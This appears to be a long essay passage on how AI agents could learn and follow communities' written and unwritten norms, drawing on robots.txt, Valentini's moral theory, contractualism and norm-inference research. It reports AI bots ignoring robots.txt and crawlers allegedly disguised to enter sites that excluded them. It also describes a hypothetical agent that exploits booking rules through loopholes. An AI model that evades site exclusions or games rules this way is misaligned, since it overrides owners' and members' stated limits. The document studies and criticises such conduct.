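If agents follow only stated rules, communities need somewhere to state them. The web has had one such place since 1994, when the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed a file called robots.txt. Crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically, had been overloading servers, so Koster and others on a mailing list agreed on a simple format in which site owners could list the pages crawlers should not fetch. For 28 years it was an informal convention that most large search engines followed. In September 2022, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, made it a proposed standard, RFC 9309.

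A robots.txt file sits at a fixed address on each site and lists the parts of the site that a named crawler, or all crawlers, may or may not fetch. The standard cannot express what a crawler may do with a page afterwards, such as train a model on it, or how an agent should behave when it posts, buys or books. The tool library could use the file to ask crawlers to stay off its booking page, but it could not use it to tell an agent to take one tool at a time. A site can also single out a crawler only if the crawler gives its real name. RFC 9309 states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. Since 2025, another group at the Task Force has been working on a vocabulary for preferences about AI use.

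AI bots don't always comply with robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that about 13 per cent of AI bots' requests ignored the file in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3 per cent two quarters earlier. TollBit benefits if the problem looks serious, but academic research has also found poor compliance. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and that some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. Amazon has added several companies' AI bots to its own robots.txt, including one that fetches pages when ChatGPT's users ask questions. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the bots can ignore the file because it isn't legally binding.

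Some companies argue that robots.txt was never meant for agents. In August 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get into sites that had excluded them. According to Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet*, Perplexity replied that fetching a page at a user's request is different from crawling. Google's documentation makes a similar distinction and explains that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt. This is the loyalty argument again, and it has some merit, since Koster was trying to stop crawlers from swamping servers, not to stop people from reading pages. But it also means that a site can state its wishes in the most widely recognised format and agents' makers may still think they don't apply.

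Online marketplaces have begun to write rules for agents. Amazon's Conditions of Use now include a set of Agent Terms, and in early 2026 eBay banned agents from placing orders without human review unless they have eBay's permission. But a written rule does not always give fair notice. When Amazon announced an Agent Policy for its sellers in March 2026, people on its seller forum complained that the link led to the wrong page. One seller asked whether "automated software" covered the ordinary programs that fetch new orders and send back tracking numbers.

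Code projects have been more specific. In 2026, LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, adopted a policy that requires a person to read and answer for everything an AI tool contributes. The policy also bars contributors from using AI tools on issues labeled "good first issue", which the project keeps for people who are learning. Experienced contributors already left those issues to beginners without a rule. Matplotlib, a plotting library, also insists on human involvement. Under the Linux kernel's guidance, contributors should name the AI tools that helped them, and agents may not add the sign-off line, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. A community can therefore put a local expectation into a sentence or two that an agent can follow.

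### Law as the rulebook

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) focus on the law, the most developed body of stated rules. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would do anything for their principals, including commit crimes. They argue that in high-stakes settings, such as government, developers should build agents that refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when a principal tells them to. Earlier scholars often imagined that someone would first have to translate statutes into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because language models can read laws as they stand. They also propose that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, which need not mean giving them rights.

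The proposal keeps loyalty but limits it. Law sets that limit better than custom does, because legislatures publish it, courts settle what it means, and citizens have recognised ways to change it. But law also relies on unwritten expectations. A duty to take reasonable care, for example, depends partly on what people in the circumstances regard as careful. An agent that followed the law would therefore still need to understand some of what a community takes for granted.

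The law also doesn't cover most of what goes on in a forum or a club. No statute limits how many drills a person may borrow from a tool library, and an agent could obey every law and still make itself unwelcome in such groups. O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned with serious harm, so their argument doesn't settle what an agent owes the library's members.

### The price of writing everything down

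*Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, compares precise rules, such as a speed limit, with vague standards, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. A rule takes more work to write because somebody has to settle the right number in advance, while a standard takes more work to apply because drivers and courts have to interpret it each time. Writing a rule is therefore worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often. This supports written rules for agents, which face the same situations again and again. A question that used to come up at the tool library twice a year may now come up every night. The argument does not help with rare situations, and as with contracts, nobody can foresee them all.

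Precise rules also encourage people to look for gaps. Suppose the library posts the rule "one tool per booking". An agent told to get four tools makes four bookings. The library changes the rule to one tool per member per day, and the agent books a second tool at a minute past midnight. Each correction also restricts members who were doing no harm, such as someone who needs a saw and the clamps to go with it. Most people would have taken only one tool under the first rule because they could see its purpose. An agent could do the same if it read rules for their purpose, but it would then have to infer what members want beyond what they have written, which this view was supposed to make unnecessary.

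In many communities, volunteers have to write the rules. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) found that Wikipedia's formal process for making norms had become resistant to change, especially change proposed by newer editors. Freeman wanted explicit rules partly to protect people outside the inner circle, but on Wikipedia, early editors wrote the rules and later ones found them hard to change.

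The usual reply is that AI agents can read long rulebooks with almost no effort, which is a good answer to one old objection. In his comments on the Perplexity ruling, published with McCarthy's post, Goldman worries that if more sites set contractual barriers, ordinary people would have to check whether they have permission to visit each one. An agent could check in seconds. Models also tend to follow a norm better when told what it is, and they could help volunteers write the norms down.

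A separate page for agents would spare human newcomers from reading all the added rules. Many code projects already keep one, a file called AGENTS.md that holds instructions for coding agents. But members would still have to notice a problem, agree on what to do about it and listen to people who think the rule is unfair. It seems sensible for communities to write down the few expectations that agents break most often or most harmfully, but unrealistic to expect them to write down the rest.

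At the tool library, an agent that follows only stated rules books all four tools, and on Saturday three members go home without one. The library then adds a one-tool limit to its page, and from the next weekend every agent that reads the page takes one tool. A clear rule may be worth one bad Saturday. But the three members had done nothing wrong, and other members will lose out when an agent breaks the next expectation that nobody thought to write down.

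The view is more attractive if loyalty includes telling the user what she would want to know. The agent would mention the pattern in the log before booking, and the fence-builder, who may have known about the custom for years, could decide for herself. An agent that follows local norms by default would ask her much the same question. But if she is on a plane and can't answer, that agent books one tool and waits, while the agent that follows only stated rules books four.

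## The case for following only norms that pass a moral test

On the third view, an agent should follow an unwritten norm only if the norm passes a moral test. The main question is then whether the one-tool limit is a good norm, which neither the agent that books one tool nor the agent that books all four considers. Supporters of this view have to say what the test is and why passing it should create a duty, since plenty of harmless customs don't bind anyone.

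### Whether a norm can create a duty by itself

People usually have a reason besides the norm itself to do what a norm requires. Drivers should stop at red lights because they might otherwise hit someone, and the fence-builder should leave some tools on the shelf because other members need them. On what the political philosopher Laura Valentini calls the deflationary view, norms can change the consequences of an action, but the bare fact that a norm requires something is never a moral reason to do it.

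In *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, Valentini tests this view on cases where the other reasons are missing. Her father-in-law once stopped at a red light in a German village late at night, although he could see that nobody was near. She grants that most southern Italians would see nothing wrong with driving on. Her better example is set at a campsite, where the Rossi family use their neighbours' grill and pans for a feast while the neighbours are out for the day. They put everything back before the neighbours return, and the neighbours notice nothing. Valentini thinks that the Rossis did something wrong, though not gravely wrong. They harmed nobody, and a property norm that allowed harmless borrowing would be just as morally acceptable, so she concludes that the wrong must lie in breaking the norm that people actually have.

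An agent could do much the same at the tool library by reserving all four tools at midnight, while the fence-builder makes up her mind, and releasing three before anyone else looks at the page. If doing this is even slightly wrong, the deflationary view seems to have missed something. But the Rossis also took a risk with other people's belongings without asking, since a pan might have burned or the owners might have come home early. Anyone who thinks this risk explains why they acted wrongly can still hold the deflationary view.

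### Respect for other people's commitments

Valentini's own explanation starts from the premise that people owe one another respect for their commitments, and not only for their general capacity to choose. A commitment is a lasting intention that guides what someone does. People can form one through a decision, such as converting to a religion, or gradually over years. If a host is committed to keeping her flat clean, her guests have a reason to take off their shoes. If a colleague wants to attend a church service, the others have a reason to start a meeting an hour later.

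Her second premise is that norms rest on commitments of this kind. Britain has a norm of queuing for the bus because enough people there intend queuing to be the standard for everyone at the stop. Their commitment must be genuine, so the norm would not exist if they dropped it whenever they arrived last. Someone who jumps the queue therefore fails to respect these people's commitment. Valentini concludes that the norm creates a pro tanto obligation, a real moral reason to act that stronger reasons can outweigh.

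The argument applies only to norms whose underlying commitments are authentic and morally permissible. A commitment is authentic, roughly, if the norm's supporters would stand by it on reflection even if nobody punished breaches. A slave's resolve to satisfy his master's every wish would not count. Valentini's example of an impermissible commitment is an apprentice baker's sincere belief that she should not serve customers from ethnic minorities. Her employer has no duty to accommodate her, because her commitment denies that people have equal moral status. Valentini (2024), in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, a summary of her later book, adds that compliance must not place too great a burden on the person who complies.

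Whole communities can sincerely support norms that are morally impermissible. Testini (2025), in *When in Rome…*, discusses honour cultures, whose norms require or permit violence in response to an insult. These norms have often been stable, and they give people a sense of identity. Their supporters may be as sincere as British people are about queueing for a bus, but the norms would still fail the test of permissibility.

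The authenticity condition makes the test stricter than Bicchieri's definition, under which mistaken beliefs about what others think can sustain a norm. Valentini regards a norm that people follow only out of such pluralistic ignorance as a kind of illusion, because it involves no real commitments to respect.

The obligation is stronger the more the norm matters to the people who hold it. Valentini compares queuing for a bus with taking off one's shoes in a Hindu temple. Suppose a visitor's shoes have never touched the street. She has no hygienic reason to remove them and may not share the worshippers' beliefs, but she removes them out of respect for people who do. Because religion is usually more central to people's lives than waiting for a bus, she has a stronger duty to follow the norm in the temple than at the bus stop.

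On this view, visitors can have a duty to follow a norm they don't share, because the duty comes from the locals' commitments. Valentini thinks a Japanese tourist in a German restaurant should tip, even if he is used to thanking staff in words and feels uncomfortable tipping. Strangers cannot look up each other's commitments, so following local norms by default is a reasonable way to respect those commitments. She adds that expecting the tourist to tip does him a very small wrong, and that the wrong can be much larger for refugees, who may have to give up practices they value.

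But a visitor does not have to join in everything. Valentini's Catholic friends are committed to attending Mass themselves, not to her attending it. Even if they supported a norm requiring everyone to practise Catholicism, it would be impermissible because it would override other people's freedom of conscience.

### Three other accounts of what a visitor owes

The principle of fair play gives a more familiar reason to follow norms. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated it in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). When people restrict their freedom under shared rules, those who benefit from their restraint owe them similar restraint. The American political philosopher John Rawls later added that the arrangement must be just and that those who benefit must have accepted the benefits voluntarily.

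Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, some neighbours find a public address system and assign each of the 365 adults in the area one day to run it. You sometimes open your window to enjoy the music or a funny story. After 138 days your turn comes, and Nozick denies that you must give up a day for a scheme you never agreed to.

His objection is strong against schemes that press benefits on people, but the tool library doesn't do that. The fence-builder went to its page and asked for a drill, which was there because other members had left it. A visitor who borrows on a day pass would owe the members the same restraint, while someone who only walks past the building would owe them nothing. Fair play also gives little support to pointless norms. Klosko defends the principle in *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms* (2024) but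 accepts that it would be unfair to demand a burdensome return for something of no value.

Outsiders owe less under Margaret Gilbert's theory of joint commitment, from *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006). People make a joint commitment when they express their readiness to commit to something together and all of them know it. Each then has a right to the others' conformity. A visitor who hasn't expressed this readiness has no such obligation to the group. Valentini doubts that the theory fits large populations. She says that if someone in a bus queue accused her of violating their joint commitment, she would not know what commitment they meant. The theory also cannot serve as a moral test by itself, because Gilbert thinks that members of a Mafia-style organisation have obligations of joint commitment to each other too, although morality outweighs them.

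Contractualists ask what people would agree to, rather than what they have agreed to. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if it breaks principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. Several arrangements often pass this test, such as queuing or drawing numbered tickets. Scanlon thought that if a community has settled on one of them, it is wrong to break it merely for convenience. This applies to visitors as well as members, but the norm must also be one that visitors could not reasonably reject. A norm that reserved the best tools for the founders' friends might therefore fail the test even if every regular liked it.

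### Letting an AI system estimate the agreement

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems should approximate what the affected parties would agree to. Ideally everyone would negotiate, but that is far too slow for most decisions. An agent could instead simulate the negotiation, or ask what would happen if everybody acted as it plans to. The least demanding method is to apply an existing rule, assuming that it matches what people would have agreed to anyway.

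One way to define the ideal agreement, which they borrow from the mathematician John Nash, is to pick the arrangement x that makes the product of everyone's gains as large as possible:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Here Δu₁(x) is how much better off the first person is under x than with no cooperation, and so on for all N people. Suppose the fence-builder and three other members each want a tool on Saturday. If each takes one, each gains 3 points compared with having no library, and the product is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. If she takes all four, she gains 6 points and the others gain only 1 each from borrowing another day, so the product falls to 6. But if the other three are away and lose nothing when she takes all four, the product is 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162. They would presumably let her have the tools, and the one-tool limit would have no purpose that weekend.

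The agent also has to consider the time and effort needed to work this out, including any spent asking people. Levine and colleagues suggest that it should choose the method whose expected benefit most exceeds the effort required. In an ordinary week, it would follow the one-tool limit. If the situation was unusual or the stakes were high, it would simulate a negotiation or consult the members.

The researchers tested part of this idea on 240 situations that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when the collaborator who owns it is unreachable. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models prompted to reason from rules did much worse on these cases than on the other half, where they did well. Models that simulated a bargain between the parties were nearly perfect on both halves but wrote the longest answers. Prompting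 the models to choose a method first gave results in between, and helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model tested.

These scores are less impressive than they look because Levine and colleagues decided the correct answers themselves by working out what a bargain would produce, so we should expect a model that simulates the same bargain to match them. The experiment doesn't show that real file owners would consent, and assuming they would is convenient for an agent trying to finish its user's task. Simulated bargaining therefore seems safer as a way to interpret a norm, or to decide when to ask, than as permission to break the norm.

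Levine and colleagues also limit what a principal may demand. An agent should be "reasonably" steerable, which rules out causing severe or permanent harm to others or preventing other people's agents from achieving their goals. An agent that books every drill in the library before the other members' agents can book one comes close to doing the latter.

### Objections to the agency-respect view

Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts that other people's commitments create duties at all. She imagines a neighbour who parades down the street every morning wearing only the national flag and would like passers-by to stand briefly to attention. Everyone on the street knows this from leaflets. The commitment is sincere and harmless, and standing still for a moment takes little effort, but Nieswandt thinks passers-by have no duty to do it. If they have any reason to, she thinks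 it is the neighbour's happiness. She also asks why it should matter that a commitment is part of a shared practice, since one person's commitment should count as well if respect for persons is the point.

Valentini could answer that the neighbour is trying to recruit people into a private project, as in the example of compulsory Catholicism. But supporters of queuing also make demands on people who never chose to queue. The difference may be that people at a bus stop need some way of deciding who boards first, whereas nobody on the street needs a parade. If so, the argument from respect for commitments is most convincing where people share something and need a common standard for using it, which is also where fair play and contractualism are most useful.

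Nieswandt's other objection is that the conditions are too loose to guide anyone. She changes the apprentice's cause from racism to sustainability, so the apprentice now refuses to serve customers who bring plastic bags. This commitment is probably permissible, but it is hard to tell whether the baker must accommodate it. Similarly, standing for a national anthem takes little effort, yet a pacifist may feel that it betrays her beliefs. In a passage that Nieswandt quotes, Valentini calls this openness "a feature, not a bug", because people with different moral views can all accept the principle. Nieswandt thinks the verdict then depends entirely on those moral views. A developer who gave an agent this test would indeed also have to supply much of the morality needed to apply it.

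Klosko, who is mainly concerned with the duty to obey the law, thinks the duty Valentini describes is too weak. That duty no longer applies when compliance is too burdensome, yet the law can require people to give up a large share of their income in taxes or risk their lives in military service. Valentini accepts that her principle often explains only a fraction of what is wrong with breaking a law, and attributes the rest to other moral reasons. Klosko replies that this brings her very close to the deflationary view. His objection matters less for unwritten norms, because they rarely require sacrifices as great as military service.

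He also suggests why a norm can seem to bind for no reason. Valentini's favourite examples feature an outsider who does not see what the norm is for. Klosko, who came to Britain from New York, found queuing useful. As for the empty road, he argues that people need a common standard for traffic and property even when they disagree about the details, so each must set aside some of their own judgement. A driver who stops at the deserted junction is deferring to that standard.

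This is also a good reason for an agent to defer, since it is new to most of the places it enters and may not see the point of their norms. But the reason is weaker for unwritten norms than for law, because Klosko has in mind standards that a state sets, ideally by democratic means.

In *Moralism and Realism in Theorizing Social Norms*, Adams (2024) objects to treating every breach of a norm as a moral matter. When he lived in Germany, he kept jaywalking despite barbed comments from bystanders. He thinks their disapproval was in order and he may have been impolite, but he does not think he wronged them. He writes that someone who jumps a queue is certainly a jerk, but may be no more than that. He also argues that in a fairly just world whose citizens supported the rule of law and international order, Valentini's view would imply that stealing a colleague's pen violates the rights of millions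 or even billions of people.

Valentini replies to all three critics, and to two others, in *Response to My Critics* (2024), which discusses whether the agency-respect principle is plausible and whether norms have moral force or force of some other kind. In earlier work, she had already partly answered Adams by arguing that the content of a norm determines whom a breach wrongs. A queue-jumper wrongs the people waiting in line, not everyone in Britain who supports queuing. This makes queue-jumping a much smaller matter, but it doesn't answer the pen example, because Adams bases the count in that case on what Valentini's later book claims about law and sovereignty.

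### When the actor may have no commitments of its own

Although Valentini did not write her argument with AI in mind, it depends little on whether an agent cares about anything the way a worshipper cares about a temple. Other people's commitments create the duty, and the visitor who takes off her shoes need not share them. So even if an AI agent has no commitments, that doesn't excuse the agent, if it can have duties, or the people who build and use it.

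The burden condition does need to change. Valentini asks whether compliance would place too great a burden on one's own agency, meaning one's ability to pursue one's own projects. An agent without projects would never bear such a burden, so every norm would meet this condition, and the agent would give up its user's interests whenever a stranger expected it to. The condition should therefore consider the burden on the principal instead.

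It can also be unclear whether a norm covers agents. This hardly matters for the one-tool limit, which concerns how much a member borrows, regardless of who types the request. It matters more in a support forum whose members expect replies to come from people. Even if an agent imitated every local custom there, just by posting it could disregard what members are committed to.

Agents can also sustain a norm themselves. Suppose most accounts on a discussion board belong to agents, and these agents all downvote posts without a summary at the top. If agents have no commitments, following this norm respects nobody, however reliably they enforce it. A newcomer might still have a practical reason to write a summary. An agent that applies the agency-respect view therefore needs to know whether a sanction reflects people's commitments, not just how often it occurs.

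Under the other theories, the agent's obligation to follow a norm comes mostly from its principal's. An agent that cannot commit itself to anything cannot be party to a joint commitment, but the fence-builder may have become party to one when she joined the library. Under fair play, the agent owes no restraint because it gains nothing from a drill, but the fence-builder does gain and so owes restraint. Contractualism applies to the agent more directly, because it depends on the agreement of the people an action affects, and the agent need not be one of them.

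Adams's objection is weaker for agents than for people. He heard the bystanders' comments himself and decided he could live with them. An agent doesn't mind being thought a jerk, so either its user, who may not know what it did, bears the disapproval or nobody does. Even if queue-jumping is only rude, developers have good reason not to release software that could be rude to thousands of strangers a day.

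### Four questions

Although these theories disagree about why norms bind, they mostly direct attention to the same facts. An agent that has noticed an unwritten norm could ask:

1. Does the norm protect someone?
2. Do members endorse it?
3. Does it wrong anyone?
4. What would compliance cost the principal?

An agent should not follow a norm that wrongs someone, however many members endorse it. If the norm wrongs no one, the agent has a reason to comply when the norm protects someone or members endorse it. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much complying would burden the principal. For example, if members of a subreddit want threads free of comments that only say thank you, an agent should not post them, since leaving them out barely inconveniences its user.

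Agents will find it hardest to judge whether a norm wrongs someone. Valentini lets her readers supply their own account of what is permissible, but an agent would get its account from its developer, whose values could override many local ones. The agent should therefore veto only norms that clearly wrong people, such as those that treat some people as inferior or force a religion on them. It shouldn't reject a dress code or a fussy formatting rule because its developer would have chosen differently. With this limit, the third view is close to following local norms by default, except when they wrong people.

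At the tool library, the one-tool limit protects members who need a tool on the same day. The volunteer at the desk could probably say whether members endorse the limit, but even if nobody has thought about it, taking four tools would still leave three people without one. The limit wrongs nobody as long as it applies to everyone. If regulars may take two tools and newcomers only one, the agent has no reason to respect the favouritism, but it still has reason to leave tools for others.

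For the fence-builder, following the norm probably means a second trip or another weekend of work. That is a minor inconvenience, so the agent should book one tool and ask the desk about the rest. Merely wanting all four tools would not justify an exception. The answer could change if she had hired a carpenter for Saturday and would have to pay him for standing idle, because she would then have a good case for an exception and the desk might well agree to it.

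Suppose the library has an agent answer its messages. The agent reads several years of correspondence and notices that the volunteers usually reply within a day but rarely reply to newcomers with foreign names. Nobody wrote this practice down, but an agent that learned local norms only by watching would learn to ignore these newcomers too.

The norm doesn't protect anyone in a way that could justify it. A person's name is no evidence that they won't return a tool, and the library could protect its tools by asking every new member for a deposit. Some volunteers may sincerely endorse the norm, and others may go along with it while privately disliking it. Sincere support wouldn't justify the norm, just as sincerity didn't justify the apprentice's refusal to serve minority customers. The norm fails the moral test because it wrongs newcomers by treating them as less worthy of an answer than their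 neighbours.

The burden on the principal doesn't justify the norm either. Answering a few more messages takes the agent seconds, and although some regulars may complain, the library has no legitimate interest in keeping people with foreign names away from them. The agent should answer these newcomers as promptly and helpfully as it answers anyone else, and tell whoever runs the library what it found in the old messages.

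An agent bound only by stated rules and instructions would probably also answer messages from people with foreign names, since its job is to answer messages and no rule tells it to leave some out. But if a volunteer told it to skip those messages, it would have no reason to refuse unless the law or another stated rule forbade skipping them. The moral test gives it a reason to refuse even without such a rule.

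## How an agent can infer an unwritten norm

The library's booking page accepts a request for four tools as readily as for one, so an agent can't learn the limit from what the software allows. *NormGym*, a test in which an agent joins a simulated community with a hidden norm, reproduces this problem: forbidden moves still work, and the only sign of a breach is a red cross that appears for one turn on whoever committed it. Real communities rarely mark breaches so clearly, so an agent has to infer the norm from what members do, what they avoid even though it would benefit them, what they punish and what they tolerate.

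### Conduct, restraint, sanctions and toleration

Members' ordinary conduct is the easiest evidence to collect, but the weakest. A log showing only single-tool loans is consistent with a one-tool limit, a two-tool limit or no limit. Ordinary conduct is mainly useful for ruling out possible norms. For example, a few Sunday loans that drew no objection make a ban on Sunday borrowing unlikely.

Restraint is more informative. Suppose a member building a shed borrows the saw on Saturday, returns it, and makes a second trip on Sunday for the drill. Something other than convenience probably explains the second trip. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) builds its method on cases like this, where people seem to act against their own interests. To notice such cases, an agent needs some idea of what members want, which a booking log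 doesn't record.

People draw the same distinction between norms and wants. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 Americans about a restaurant with a tray return station. A diner, Bailey, leaves a tray on the table, and Casey, who sees this, either asks Bailey to return it or keeps quiet. Participants thought a tray-return norm less likely once Bailey had left the tray, and more likely again if Casey objected. They also thought a norm would make Bailey more likely to return the tray, whether or not Bailey wanted to. Models that included both norms and desires predicted judgements well in this case and a similar one about littering, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. The correlations for a model with norms alone were only 0.38 and 0.46.

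Sanctions are stronger evidence of a norm than conduct is, because people seldom object to things they don't mind. But many sanctions are silence, avoidance or exclusion, and as Wynn and colleagues point out, these often don't reveal which behaviour caused them. Moderators also often delete posts without giving a reason. Comparing behaviours that were received differently in otherwise similar situations can help an agent narrow down the cause. When Mittal and colleagues looked for norms in recovery forums, they chose posts whose replies had the widest spread of scores, so that their three coders could compare welcome and unwelcome replies to the same person.

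Toleration is the hardest of the four to interpret. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) uses replies that stay up and attract engagement to identify the kinds of reply a community repeatedly accepts. The paper assumes that repeated acceptance reflects preference, but acknowledges that any single reply is a noisy signal. The signal must be very noisy on Reddit, where moderators remove few norm-breaking comments. Toleration is stronger evidence of acceptance when somebody saw the act, had a reason to object, and could easily have done so.

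### What a model knows before it arrives

A language model already knows some norms because its training text is full of people praising and scolding each other. It knows widely shared norms best. *Emergence of Social Norms in Large Language Model-based Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that language models have an inadequate understanding of norms specific to one culture. They presumably understand norms specific to one tool library even less, since those may not appear in any text.

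An agent can still use its training to decide which norms are worth considering. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could supply the starting probabilities for a more systematic method. A model trained on text about lending libraries would assign a reasonable probability to a limit on loans and almost none to a rule that people may borrow only on odd-numbered dates. But an agent could go wrong by treating its starting guess as the answer. Most places welcome thanks, so an agent that relied on general manners would keep posting thank-you comments in the subreddits that delete them.

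### A worked example

Bayesian inference combines a starting guess with evidence. For each possible norm, the agent estimates how likely the observed conduct would be if the norm existed and if it did not, then shifts its belief towards the better explanation.

Suppose the fence-builder's agent starts with a belief of 0.1 that the library bars taking more than one tool at a time. It assumes that members would take several tools on 20 per cent of visits if there were no norm, and on 2 per cent if there were one. (All these figures are invented.) It then reads 20 loans in the log, all for a single tool. The chance of such a run is

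without the norm: 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115

with the norm: 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.668

Weighting each chance by the agent's starting belief gives its new belief in the norm:

(0.1 × 0.668) / (0.1 × 0.668 + 0.9 × 0.0115) ≈ 0.87

Then a member takes two tools. The agent assumes that such an act draws a sanction 70 per cent of the time if there is a norm and 1 per cent of the time if there isn't, when somebody may just be in a bad mood. It has to count both the act and the reaction. Using the unrounded belief of 0.866, a breach that draws a sanction gives

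(0.866 × 0.02 × 0.7) / (0.866 × 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.134 × 0.2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.98

and a breach that everyone tolerates gives

(0.866 × 0.02 × 0.3) / (0.866 × 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.134 × 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

So one tolerated breach undoes nearly everything the agent learned from 20 loans. The breach alone would lower its belief to about 0.39, because members seldom do this when a norm exists. An objection would then raise the belief, and tolerance would lower it further. Tan and Ong's participants reasoned similarly about Bailey and Casey. But the library's log records loans, not remarks at the desk, so an agent that reads only the log can't tell whether anyone objected. It should keep its belief at about 0.39 and not count the missing reaction as tolerance.

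The result also depends heavily on how often members would want several tools. If they would take more than one on only 5 per cent of visits without a norm, and on 0.5 per cent with a norm, the same 20 loans raise the agent's belief that the norm exists from 0.1 to just 0.22. The increase is small because taking one tool shows little restraint when members rarely want more. The calculation also assumes that the loans are independent. If one cautious member made all 20, the agent has mostly learned about her habits.

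A single fussy volunteer can mislead the agent too. Suppose he scolds people who take two tools so often that they would face a sanction 20 per cent of the time even without a norm. If the agent knows this, seeing someone take two tools and get scolded would lower its belief in the norm from 0.87 to 0.69, because the breach is stronger evidence against the norm than the scolding is for it. An agent that didn't know about the volunteer would raise its belief to 0.98. The same problem arises on a forum where one moderator does most of the deleting. An agent can reduce this problem by checking whether different people object to the same thing.

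### Inferring many norms at once

A real newcomer doesn't know which norm to test. Oldenburg and Tan gave their learning agent 68 candidate norms, including both prohibitions and obligations. They placed it in a simulated orchard beside a river, where apples grew more slowly as the water became polluted. Three experienced agents already followed five norms. One required the cleaner to clean the river when it was more than 30 per cent dirty, and another required the farmer to give the cleaner apples in return.

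For each candidate norm, the learner worked out what an agent pursuing its own rewards would do if it were in force, and compared this with what the others did. It used no sanctions. It learned most of the five norms within 300 time steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error, without a model of the rules, can need millions. The speed comes from the strong assumption that everyone else already knows the norms and mostly follows them.

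The learner never became confident that the farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner, and its belief ended at around 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, and the learner took these failures as evidence that there was no such duty. People would make allowances for an obligation that is hard to fulfil. An agent that saw a library's members return tools late during a week of heavy snow should likewise hesitate to conclude that nobody cares about punctuality.

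The more common error was to infer norms that didn't exist. With all five norms in force, the learner identified 83 per cent of them by the end, but only 32 per cent of the norms it had accepted were real. For example, it inferred that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. The river never got that dirty because the cleaner kept cleaning it. At the tool library, the learner might likewise infer a rule against borrowing the cement mixer in January, although members are only avoiding the frost. The learner also assessed each candidate norm separately, so it tended to accept several overlapping versions of one rule.

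False norms can also spread between learners. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan put three learning agents together with no experienced agents to copy. Each tried out norms it thought might exist and took the others' behaviour as evidence. They converged on a shared set of norms, many of which served no purpose. Something similar could happen in the booking log if several members' agents each took one tool to be safe. The next agent would take those bookings as evidence of a one-tool limit that no member had wanted.

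### Learning from public sanctions

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn norms from what is punished rather than from how others behave. Each agent can see every sanction and trains a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group will approve of a behaviour or punish it. If an agent could have punished another but didn't, that counts as approval.

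Each agent also receives a small bonus for punishing when its classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 0.5 or more, and a penalty, usually twice as large, for punishing when the probability is lower. Weak patterns in early, nearly random punishment therefore grow into shared norms. An agent that only needs to follow norms could use the classifier without the bonus, which would avoid some of the dangers of letting software enforce norms.

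Vinitsky and colleagues tested the method in a simulated field of red, green and blue berries, where each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green. Groups with the classifier and bonus settled on one colour more often and earned more overall, even after losses from punishment. But some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred.

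The classifier can mislabel behavior. Agents in this field also zapped each other to get at berries, and the classifier recorded those attacks as disapproval. Honking is ambiguous too, because drivers also honk to warn people. For an agent in a human community, counting every missed chance to punish as approval is even worse. A member who says nothing about two borrowed drills may not have noticed, may dislike arguments, or may plan to mention it to the regulars later.

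An effective norm also leaves little evidence of itself, because nobody gets punished for something the group has stopped doing. With continued training, the classifier may then no longer predict the group's disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues ended the classifier's training partway through for this reason. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, groups whose classifiers kept learning did well at first and then lost much of the gain, although the exact cause is uncertain. An agent that joins a well-behaved forum may find few sanctions to learn from, so it needs to keep a record of old ones and notice what members avoid doing.

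The method also worked less well when agents could learn only from sanctions they had witnessed. Newcomers are usually in this position, since people often express disapproval in a private message or after someone has left.

This system defines a transgression as whatever the group has punished, and Vinitsky and colleagues write that the agents' behaviour has no "objective normative status" beyond that. Even an agent that had learned accurately that the library's volunteers ignore newcomers with foreign names would still need a moral test to reject the practice. Sanctions also do not establish that members endorse a norm, because people sometimes enforce norms that they privately reject.

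### Normative modules

Wynn and colleagues use language models, which can state a suspected norm in words. In their experiments, a small newcomer model answers exam questions alongside two agents that follow a hidden norm, such as ending every message with "(end)" or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the others refuse to share their answers. The newcomer sometimes takes part and sometimes only watches, especially early on.

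A normative module is a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's draft to fit the norm before the others see it. It can run on a larger model than the newcomer does. Wynn and colleagues compared four module designs with a baseline that had no module and only kept the last ten discussions in the newcomer's prompt.

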